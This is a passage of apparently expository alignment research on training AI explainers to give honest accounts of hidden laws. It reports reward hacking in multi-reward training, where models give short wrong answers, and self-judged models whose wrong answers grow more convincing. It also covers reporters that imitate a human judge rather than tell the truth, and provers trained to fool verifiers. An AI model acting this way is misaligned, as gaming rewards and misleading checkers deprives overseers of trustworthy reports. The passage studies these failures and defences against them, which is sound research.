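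The theorems are about questions that ask for the value of one variable, such as whether the sun shone, so they do not quite cover hidden laws. Friedl and colleagues leave questions about the causal structure of the world to later work. The theorems also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Dropping these two restrictions probably would not make honesty easier to achieve.

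The second result does not rule out training methods that favour honest models in other ways, such as by examining their internal workings. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the model instead learns during training how good the oversight of each example was, and in use it has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This relies on the model correctly inferring what an ideal evaluator would approve after training only with imperfect ones.

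### Is a well-assisted person the best judge available?

One objection to imitative generalisation, which takes its prior from human judgment, is that people are bad at judging how probable even simple claims are. Its supporters reply that nobody has a better prior than a person with the best help AI can give. If this person decided that a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Science doesn't remove the need for a prior, because scientists still have to choose among the theories that fit their data. The person also only has to say whether a change makes a long, complicated text more or less plausible, not assign the text a probability.

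This is a reasonable defence of using human judgment, because the alternatives have priors too. A brevity score's prior, for example, can depend on which words a language has. Good advice would also correct some of the failures described above. An assistant could remind the judge that an explanation's length is weak evidence of its accuracy, or point out known laws with exponents that are not whole numbers.

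However, a person can adopt a better prior only if they recognise that it is better. The raters in the forecasting tournament were forecasters themselves, and they still rewarded length. Karvetski and colleagues could show that this was a mistake only because they had the forecasts' outcomes. The assistants may also be models trained for human approval, and such training made Wen and colleagues' model more misleading.

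Christiano and colleagues tested the idea of assistance on the diamond vault and found that it fails even if the assistants are honest. They first considered a human assistant who operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that people could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's conclusion gives the wrong answer and loses reward.

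But a reporter could instead copy an ideal observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would do as well in training as a truthful reporter and would fail only when a plan exploited something no person knew about.

Honest AI assistants would teach people about more kinds of tampering, and the reporter could then copy the best-informed person. As people learn more, copying the judge differs from telling the truth in fewer cases. The difference disappears entirely only if people can learn everything the predictor has learned with similar resources.

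In the probe's world, an assistant could teach the judge about screened forces, which would help the judge favor the true law over F = 0.908/r^2.14. But it couldn't help the judge decide whether absorption or decay causes the fading, unless people had already seen other forces behave in one of these ways. Without such evidence, a careful judge would rate the two explanations equally, and the shorter one would win.

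## When does the combined reward prefer a false explanation?

Brevity can decide between absorption and decay because no reading favours either. When the readings do favour the true law, a false explanation can still earn the higher combined reward if it is short enough or plausible enough. It wins when

λ · [length(true) − length(false)] + μ · [plausibility(false) − plausibility(true)] > fit(true) − fit(false)

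Here, fit is the prediction score. The left side is the false explanation's initial advantage, and the right side is the evidence against it in nats. One nat means the readings are about 2.7 times as probable under the true law as under the false one.

### Twelve readings and a hundred

Suppose someone takes readings at distances spread evenly between r = 1 and r = 2, with random errors of about 5% of the pull. A law that misses the true pull by a fraction d then scores lower than the true law by an average of d²/(2 × 0.05²) nats per reading. For the false law F = 0.86/r², the average of d² is 0.00083, so the true law leads by an average of 0.00083/0.005, or about 1/6 of a nat, per reading. Its average lead is 2 nats after 12 readings and about 17 after 100.

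The false law is nine words shorter because it leaves out "and fades exponentially on a scale of ten units". We assume the judge also rates it one point higher, as in the earlier training-step example. The table compares the weights from that example with a larger pair.

| Weights | False law's head start | After 12 readings | After 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1, μ = 1 | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | True law ahead by 0.1 | True law ahead by 14.8 |
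| λ = 0.5, μ = 2 | 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 | False law ahead by 4.5 | True law ahead by 10.2 |

These figures are averages. Random errors typically shift the evidence from twelve readings by about 2 nats in either direction, so with the lighter weights, the two laws are almost equally likely to earn the higher reward after twelve readings. The false law fits better than the true one in about one in six sets of twelve readings.

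Each additional point of the false law's initial advantage takes about six more readings to overcome. With the heavier weights, the true law overtakes the false one after about 39 readings. If each word is penalized by 10 bits (6.9 nats), as in the message-length calculation, the true law needs about 380 readings.

More data help here only if the program adds up the log probabilities of the readings. Some rewards use an average instead, such as the equation-finding method with the physics penalty, which scores fit by the average squared error. If the probe's program averaged the log probabilities, the true law's lead would still be 1/6 of a nat after a million readings, and the false law would get the higher reward with either pair of weights. Developers could avoid this by dividing λ and μ by the number of readings too.

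### A tie that data cannot break

Suppose the explainer has the right formula and must also give a cause, which is in fact decay. The absorption explanation is three words shorter, which is worth 0.3 points at λ = 0.1, and the two explanations fit equally well however many readings there are. With μ = 1, decay scores higher only if the judge finds it more than 1.35 times as plausible as absorption (e^0.3 = 1.35). More readings would eventually correct the choice of 0.86/r², but they can't correct a choice of absorption over decay.

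An explanation that names no cause is shorter than both, so it should score higher. But if the judge gives 0.5 extra points to explanations that seem complete, adding "space absorbs it" raises the reward by 0.2 points, even after losing 0.3 for length. The explainer then learns to name a cause that the readings don't support.

### What sums, products and pass marks let through

Developers can also put each score on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them in other ways. The scores below are invented.

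| Explanation | Fit | Brevity | Plausibility | Sum | Product | At least 0.5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True law | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.38 | Yes |
| F = 0.86/r² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.58 | Yes |
| "The pull gets weaker with distance" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.30 | No |

The sum ranks the vague explanation above the true law because top scores for brevity and plausibility make up for a poor fit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. According to *RVPO* (2026), it can happen even when the program first standardises each score. The original combined reward is less prone to it because its prediction score is a logarithm with no lower limit, so a terrible fit can outweigh any advantage in brevity.

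The product and the pass marks exclude the vague explanation but not the false law. Under either rule, a single low score can also rule out an explanation. If the judge gave the true law 0.1 for plausibility, its product would drop to 0.05 and it would fail the pass mark, while its sum would drop only to 1.6.

A pass mark for fit also discards evidence. With 5% random errors, the true law typically misses a reading by 5.0% and the false law by 5.8%. If the pass mark is a typical miss of up to 6%, both laws pass. If the shorter passing explanation then gets the higher reward, the false law wins however many readings there are. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) proposes a compromise where improvements to a score count for more below a threshold than above it.

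### Training finds the mistakes in the scores

When a program ranks four finished explanations, only errors in those four sets of scores can make the ranking wrong. Training tries far more explanations, so it is much more likely to find some whose scores are too high.

Even just picking the highest-scoring candidate has this effect. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study a score whose errors average zero and are no more extreme than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most σ√(2 log K) on average. If σ is 1 point, this limit is 1.7 points for 4 candidates and 4.3 points for 10,000, while the true law's lead in fit after 12 readings was only 2.

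Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when selection goes further. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they selected answers, or trained a language model, to score well with a proxy. The score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the formula

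true score = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Simple noise can't explain the fall in the true score. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, and the noise makes up a third of the proxy's variance, then two thirds of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true score keeps rising.

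Giving the proxy more training data raises the achievable gain only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is how far the model may move from its starting point, measured like d². Once K is well above log M, optimising harder brings no further real gain and risks making the answers worse. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 60,000 raises √(log M) by only 31%. The paper's experiments with proxies of three sizes closely matched the predicted growth. For the probe's judge, collecting many more plausibility ratings would make it safe to train the model only slightly further.

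### When one score is easier than the others

When a reward combines several scores, training can raise the total by improving only the easiest one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers. In the full experiments, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% to 37.5% after training with fixed weights. It rose to 60.7% when the program instead kept shifting weight to whichever scores were lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

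Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared ways of combining two scores. An answer to a mathematics problem earned one point if it was correct and another if it was shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Problems solved at least once in four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of the two scores | 22.0% | 9 |
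| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| The lower of the two scores | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With the three middle rewards, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guess. Taking the lower of the two scores rewards an answer only if it is both correct and short, so a long correct answer gets nothing, while a short guess is rewarded when it happens to be right, as it sometimes is.

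A small weight on brevity did not prevent this because GRPO, the training method from the earlier example, usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and one is short. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The short answer is 0.075 above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.043 gives 1.73, which determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. With a weight of 0.001, the result is still 1.73, because the distance and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Leaving out the division did not help when the two scores had equal weights.

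The last reward in the table counts brevity only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that this kind of reward leads training to the harder task, whereas any rule that treats both scores alike and rewards either one on its own leads it to the easier one.

For the probe, developers could reward brevity and plausibility only in explanations that predict well. This gate would stop the explainer from writing short, plausible nonsense, but the gate in the mathematics experiment used an answer key. A gate based on readings between 1 and 2 would let F = 0.86/r² through, and the brevity reward would then favour it.

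### Do the scores make the same mistakes?

Combining scores protects best against false explanations when the scores are unlikely to be wrong together. The probe's scores are not independent in this way. Brevity and plausibility both favour the inverse-square law because it is familiar.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

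p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation is 0.5.

One test used pairs drawn from 15 open models. On the worst dataset, 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3%.

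Pairing models from different families helped very little. When the team read the models' judgments from their activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More capable judges may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors.

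Adding judges has limited value for the same reason. According to a formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), k judges whose biases have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. One measurement of nine leading models, cited by Gorbett and colleagues, gave about the same result.

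Nobody can detect a fully shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates familiar laws by two points, their scores are the same as if familiar laws deserved two points more. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so finding such an error requires outside information or further assumptions.

### When the judge and the reader are copies of the explainer

The scores are least independent when one model answers the questions, judges its own answers, and trains on those judgments. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B do this with school mathematics problems and no answer key. The format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

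The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. After training, a Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still passed 55% of the wrong ones. Training against the panel's verdicts did not solve the problem.

A judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the models reasoned step by step and got 76% to 88% of the problems right, the overstatement was only 9 to 13 percentage points. Hidden laws leave much more room for overstatement, because models seldom recovered the complete altered laws in SciLaws-Bench.

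An explanation can also seem clearer than it is when the reader is a copy of the explainer. Suppose the explainer writes that the pull "fades on the usual scale". A copy may use ten units because it has the same defaults, and so predict accurately, but a person wouldn't know which scale to use. This can happen even if the two models never train together.

If the explainer, judge and reader are the same model, the readings are the only part of the reward that can contradict its assumptions. The model writes an inverse-square law and rates it as plausible because its prior favors such laws, and it can easily calculate predictions from the law. Twelve readings provide 2 nats of evidence against that law.

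For mathematics problems, Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, and this judge could solve most of the problems. For a hidden law, the judge would have to work out its own law from the readings. A copy of the explainer with the same twelve readings might also arrive at F = 0.86/r² and accept it.

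## Which further checks test the explanation itself?

A judge that works out its own law from the same twelve readings as the explainer can make the same mistake. A reading taken somewhere else could help correct both laws.

### Measuring where the rivals disagree

At r = 10, the false law F = 0.86/r² gives 2.3 times the true pull. If random errors are about 5% of the pull, a single reading there favours the true law by about 358 nats on average, as much as 2,000 readings between r = 1 and r = 2 would. The false law's shorter wording gave it an advantage of only about 62 nats, even at 10 bits per word, so this one reading would reverse the ranking. A reading at the same distance also favours the true law over the rival with the unusual exponent, F = 0.908/r^2.14, by about 124 nats.

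To find such an experiment, a program can calculate what each rival law predicts for every measurement it could make, then choose the measurement where the predictions differ most relative to the measurement error. If that error were about 0.01 at every distance, r = 10 would be a poor choice, because both predicted pulls are smaller than the error and a reading would favour the true law by only about 0.1 nats. At r = 0.5, where the laws predict pulls of 3.80 and 3.44, a reading would favour the true law by more than 600 nats.

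Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example in which more data of the same kind never helps. An object circles a fixed centre, and its attraction to the centre either falls with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If both forces equal 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so nobody could identify the law even from a perfect recording of the orbit.

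Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 can distinguish the two laws, because the spring-like force accelerates it eight times as strongly as the force in the other law. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. If the measurement error is 0.1, someone who picks the law with the closer prediction is wrong about a quarter of the time after one release and 1.5% of the time after ten.

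Yuan and Liu prove that, for well-behaved sets of candidate laws, experimenters can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if every pair of different laws has some permitted experiment that tells them apart. They define a law as the rule for how things move. Absorption and decay give the probe the same rule, so no reading can distinguish them, and the theorem counts them as one law.

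A program can sometimes detect such a dead end in advance. The method in *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) slightly changes the constants in a proposed law and calculates how the predictions change. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data cannot determine those constants. A further calculation tests whether this holds for every experiment of the permitted kind. In the probe's decay account, for instance, the carriers' speed v and lifetime τ affect the predictions only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions the same. The experimenter would then know to look for a different kind of experiment instead of taking more readings.

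Shetty and Braga-Neto used the same idea to audit the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics. For each claim that earned top marks for naming a mechanism, they fitted the rival explanation named in the rubric to 65 permitted experiments and checked whether any experiment could distinguish the claim from its rival. In two worlds, models score higher under the rubric for saying "fractional operator" instead of "power law", although the two give identical forces.

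The audit changes how to read the benchmark's results. In those two worlds, every model that predicted accurately failed on explanation (15 of 15 model-world combinations, averaged over five runs). They account for 10 of GPT-5.5's 55 public runs, so they could explain most of its 11 or more runs that predicted accurately but failed on explanation. But in worlds where the benchmark's default experiment was enough to settle every graded claim, accurate models still failed on explanation in 5 of 9 combinations. In the world with a screened force like the probe's, the default experiment could not determine the screening length, but other experiments could.

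Choosing experiments by disagreement is a reasonable rule but not always the best one. Shetty and Braga-Neto compared several rules on 62 systems of equations whose form was already known. The typical error in the constants was 0.88% with random experiments and 0.28% with experiments chosen by disagreement. Choosing the experiment expected to leave the smallest squared error in the constants did best, at 0.16%, but the test measured exactly what that rule minimises.

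Good experiments are also of little use to a model that never thinks of the right law. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine models on 80 simulated worlds. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the true law passed the hidden tests once its constants were fitted to the data the model had collected. Those data were good enough to fit the true law, though perhaps not to distinguish it from other laws. Better data from another model seldom helped either. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra solved, the other models' failed laws passed in only 11 of 197 cases after refitting to GPT-6 Astra's data. The models also chose between revisions by how well each fitted the existing data, although they could have tested the revisions on new predictions.

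*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that does run such a test. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the agent tests rival formulas, then records the surviving formula's prediction for a crystal it has not yet tried. Because the agent cannot adjust the formula after seeing the result, a correct prediction is better evidence than a good fit. That evidence still supports only what the formula predicts and leaves any causal explanation untested.

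### Changing what the explanation names

An explanation that names a cause implies that changing the cause will change the outcome. The explanation "The pull weakens as the session goes on" predicted the held-out readings when the experimenter moved the probe steadily outward. Holding the probe at r = 1.5 for an hour refutes it, because the pull stays at 0.383.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a training signal. The hidden law is the scoring rule inside a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The explainer receives two answers to a question, along with which one scored higher, and names features that may raise the reward model's score. Another language model then adds a named feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes that feature from the higher-scoring answer, which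 should lower its score.

One proposed feature, putting the answer before any background, was tested on the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. That edit also supplied a clear, correct statement, so the position may not have caused the increase. A cleaner test removed the feature from a good answer by moving its conclusion from the beginning to after the reasons, which lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

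He and colleagues first trained the explainer on features written by GPT-4o, then trained it to prefer features that had passed both tests over those that had not. The table gives results for one reward model, on 300 new pairs of answers with three features each.

| Explainer | Feature predicts the preferred answer | Passes the add test | Passes the remove test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
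| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before training on test results | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after it | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

To measure prediction, a second model read the feature and picked the answer that matched it better. This resembles giving an explanation to a reader, and the trained explainer would have earned an excellent score if the reward were based on this test alone. But at least 43% of its features predicted the preferred answer and failed one or both of the edits. Some of these features probably only correlate with whatever raises the reward model's score, as time correlated with distance in the probe's session.

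A failed test does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, because an edit can damage the answer in other ways. An irrelevant feature can also pass by luck. If irrelevant edits moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of such features would pass both tests.

A retraining experiment gives separate evidence that the explainer found real biases. He and colleagues used features that had survived the tests to identify six habits that one reward model seemed to favour without good reason, including padding and needlessly polished language. They retrained the model on examples in which the worse answer had these habits. Its accuracy on a test of resistance to such habits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

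The method suits a reward model because researchers can edit its input as often as they like. In the probe's world, nobody can empty the space to test for absorption or slow the carriers to test for decay. Even where people can intervene, a successful test shows that the factor named in the explanation makes a difference, but may not show how.

### Checking the claims that can be checked

Many explanations mix claims that nobody can verify with claims that a program can check. For example, a natural language autoencoder's explanations may name people who appear in the text the model was reading. In July 2026, a researcher changed the autoencoder's reward to make use of these checkable claims.

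The researcher first trained an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B in the usual way. The share of variance explained rose from 0.185 to 0.413, but a language model classified about 90% of the specific claims in the explanations as unsupported by the text.

A word-swap test showed that these mostly false details still helped the reconstructor. Replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the share of variance explained by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topic and style while keeping the details lowered it by only 0.072. In one explanation, swapping the details, such as "Bing Maps" for "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" for "Austin", lowered the share by 0.89, while changing the subject from geography to accounting lowered it by 0.003.

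The difference was even larger in an autoencoder released by Anthropic. Dingeto had found that changing a single claim in one of the released autoencoders rarely did noticeable harm. Both results can be true if the information is spread over many details, because the word-swap test replaced them all at once.

Deleting the details would have damaged the reconstruction, so the researcher tried to make the model's details accurate. A program listed the names, numbers and similar details in each explanation and searched for them in the original text. The share it found became an extra term in the reward. If an explanation mentioned Jake and 17, and only Jake was in the text, it scored 0.5.

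| Further training steps | Share of details found in the text | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The explanations became more than three times as accurate by this measure, and the reconstruction did not get worse. Ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. The same judges had preferred explanations from after the ordinary training over those from before it only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The false details were evidently not needed for a good reconstruction, but the original reward gave the autoencoder no incentive to replace them with true ones.

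This was one experiment on one model, and more than half the details were still missing from the text at the end. The program accepted only exact matches, so it would reject "seventeen" where the text has "17". It would also accept "Jake sold the house" when the text says that Jake bought it, so an explainer could raise its score by copying names without understanding the passage any better.

Nobody knows whether an explainer that learns to be accurate about names also becomes more accurate about what the model is thinking. It may learn a general habit of reporting what the activation contains, or it may learn to be careful only about the details that the program looks up. Both habits earn the same reward, just as the direct translator and the human simulator do on simple scenes. Developers could test for the general habit by rewarding accurate names and then checking whether accuracy about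 numbers improves too. An improvement would be encouraging but limited evidence, because numbers in a text are much more like names than like the model's private thoughts.

### Practising where the law is known

In a world whose law is known, developers can base the reward on how well the whole explanation matches the truth. They could train the explainer on thousands of such worlds and hope that it still explains well when given data whose law nobody knows. This works only if the skill transfers to laws that were not in its training. Experiments in 2026 found limited transfer.

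Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, built 27 families of simulated problems in which an agent runs experiments, then commits to an answer, such as which part of a circuit is faulty. A 9-billion-parameter model practised on most of the families and learned from its own successful attempts and some by stronger models. On twelve of the families it had practised on, its success rate on new problems rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. On three families kept out of training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%.

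The gain on the three unpractised families came from two of them, and the model never solved a problem in the third. Three families are too few to show that the skill transfers generally. Part of the improvement was better formatting, since the share of attempts that ended in an invalid reply fell from 9.0% to 1.6%.

Reinforcement learning produced a larger but narrower gain. Lorup trained the same model to judge whether a laboratory's claimed treatment effect holds up by analysing the data and running a replication. Its success rate on new problems of this type rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. On a different laboratory task, deciding whether two measuring methods are interchangeable, its success rate went from 14.1% to 12.5%. When a third of the training used the second task, success on that task rose to 32.8%, but success on the first reached only 58.3%. Each result comes from a single training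 run.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with grid puzzles in which a player draws a path and must work out the hidden rules for which paths count. The team trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games, mainly rewarding it for each level it solved. On 17 games with new rules, it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. Its average score on four outside tests of rule-finding, which included ciphers and unfamiliar physics, rose by 4.1 percentage points. A 9-billion-parameter model did not improve.

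The reward in these puzzles was only loosely connected to knowing the rules. When Ning and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B the true rules before training, its score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it often failed for other reasons. The same help raised Claude Opus 5 from 59.9 to 97.8. Ning and colleagues also tried giving extra credit to attempts that proposed a hypothesis the model still held at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than treating all attempts in the game alike. They suggest that a false hypothesis can survive a whole game and receive the credit.

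Training can also teach a model shortcuts. One of Lorup's families has questions about cause and effect, some of which call for an experiment that changes two things together. Before training, the model answered 5 of 23 such questions from passive observations alone; after training, it did so for 19 of 24. Its overall success in the family hardly changed, because estimates from passive observations are sometimes close enough to pass. Lorup recommends checking the record of experiments as well as the answer before using an attempt for training.

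The choice of worlds also affects the explainer's honesty. Suppose developers simulate the probe's world, write "absorption" in the answer key, and reward explanations that name it. No reading supports absorption over decay, so the explainer can earn the reward only by guessing, and training would teach it to state guesses as facts. Training on the two DiscoverPhysics worlds that reward the words "fractional operator" would have the same effect. Lorup's filters remove problems that the permitted experiments cannot settle. Some of the laboratory problems also require the answer "insufficient evidence" when the data do not settle the question.

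Neither team trained a model to write explanations in prose. Lorup's programs check exact answers, and Ning and colleagues reward solved levels. Their results are evidence that practice can improve experimenting and rule-finding a little, but they do not show whether a habit of writing true explanations would transfer. Such transfer would also be hard to confirm, because a model can learn what the designers of simulated worlds tend to write and, within those worlds, score as well as a model that follows the evidence.

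### A probability for each claim

A single score for a whole explanation can hide a weak claim among strong ones. Suppose the probe's explanation makes three independent claims, with these invented probabilities: the pull falls with the square of the distance (0.95), it also fades exponentially (0.90), and space absorbs it (0.50). The whole explanation then has a 0.43 probability of being true. Someone who sees only that figure can't tell that the third claim is much less certain than the first two.

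Bengio and colleagues propose a design that would give each claim its own probability. Its Explainer generates statements that might help answer a question, and its Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The system can then average its answer over the possible combinations of true and false statements. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to the claim that the pull fades exponentially. If the claim is true, the pull at r = 10 might have a 99% chance of being below 0.005, and if it is false, a 1% chance. The overall probability that the pull is below 0.005 is then 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 0.89.

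The probability of the fading claim affects the answer, so a reading at r = 10 can correct that probability. Bengio and colleagues also want training to penalise inconsistent probabilities, which should discourage the model from giving plausible reasons that do not support its conclusion. This is an advantage over a model that writes its explanation separately from its prediction.

The absorption claim does not affect any predicted reading, so its probability depends on the prior. An even prior would leave absorption and decay equally probable, which is appropriate because the readings can't distinguish them. But Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one example, a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, which could lead the system to assign absorption a high probability just because its description is shorter.

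The proposal also tries to keep the Predictor from repeating what people say. The Predictor's training data would distinguish verified facts from records that somebody made a claim. When a source claims that the pull fades because space absorbs it, the Explainer must separately state that space absorbs the pull, and the Predictor must estimate whether that statement is true. The source might have made the claim because it is true, or because it is a popular theory.

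Several assumptions have to hold for the probabilities to be accurate:

- The true causal model is among those the system can represent, and the data become informative enough to identify what observations can reveal about it.
- Training has enough computation to bring the Predictor close to the correct Bayesian probabilities.
- Facts about the world usually explain what people say better than an account based only on what other people have said.
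- Statements keep their ordinary meaning inside the system, so that "space absorbs the pull" does not come to stand for something else that happens to help with prediction.

Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments for the last two and suggest testing them, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives paraphrases and translations of a statement the same probability. They do not provide a finished method for labelling the data or report a trained system.

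They also acknowledge that the design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor's network could contain information that the Explainer never states. Developers could check the stated probabilities on claims that are later settled, since about 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true. This check would not work for claims that are never settled.

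### Rewarding a rival for finding faults

A judge may not notice that F = 0.86/r² lacks a term for the fading. Rewarding a second model for exposing mistakes gives it an incentive to look for such omissions. It could propose the screened law, point out that the two laws disagree at r = 10, and request a reading there. The judge would then only need to see that the reading, 0.0037, is closer to the screened law's prediction than to the 0.0086 predicted by the first law, which is much easier than discovering the screened law.

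In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models argue for different answers, a person decides which made the better case, and the winner earns the reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They showed that under idealised conditions, with both sides arguing perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments could get correct answers to much harder questions.

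Experiments have given debate some support. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters. Model judges were correct 76% of the time, compared with 48%. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges reliably did better with debate than when they listened to one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. Debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the results were mixed otherwise.

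Prover-verifier training instead uses a rival to train the checker. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained a larger model, the prover, to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and, in another role, wrong solutions that would fool it. Repeating this made the verifier harder to fool and the honest solutions easier for people to check in a limited time, but people became worse at judging the deceptive ones.

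The verifier learned from an answer key, which developers do not have for a hidden law. Debate does not need a key during training, but it needs a judge who usually sides with the truth after hearing both sides. Khan's judges could rely on genuine quotations. For the probe, new readings could serve the same purpose if the debaters can ask for them. Without new evidence, the judge has only the arguments and may again choose the more familiar law.

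The rival also has to be able to find the fault. A copy of the explainer may also miss the screened law. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate, even when the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other assigns each a probability. They proved that an honest debater can succeed without far more computation than its opponent, but only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

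When the explainer names absorption as the cause of the fading, a rival could still be useful by showing that decay predicts the same readings. It would not need to show that absorption is false. If the judge penalizes unsupported claims, the explainer loses reward whenever it names either cause, and it can learn to leave the cause out.
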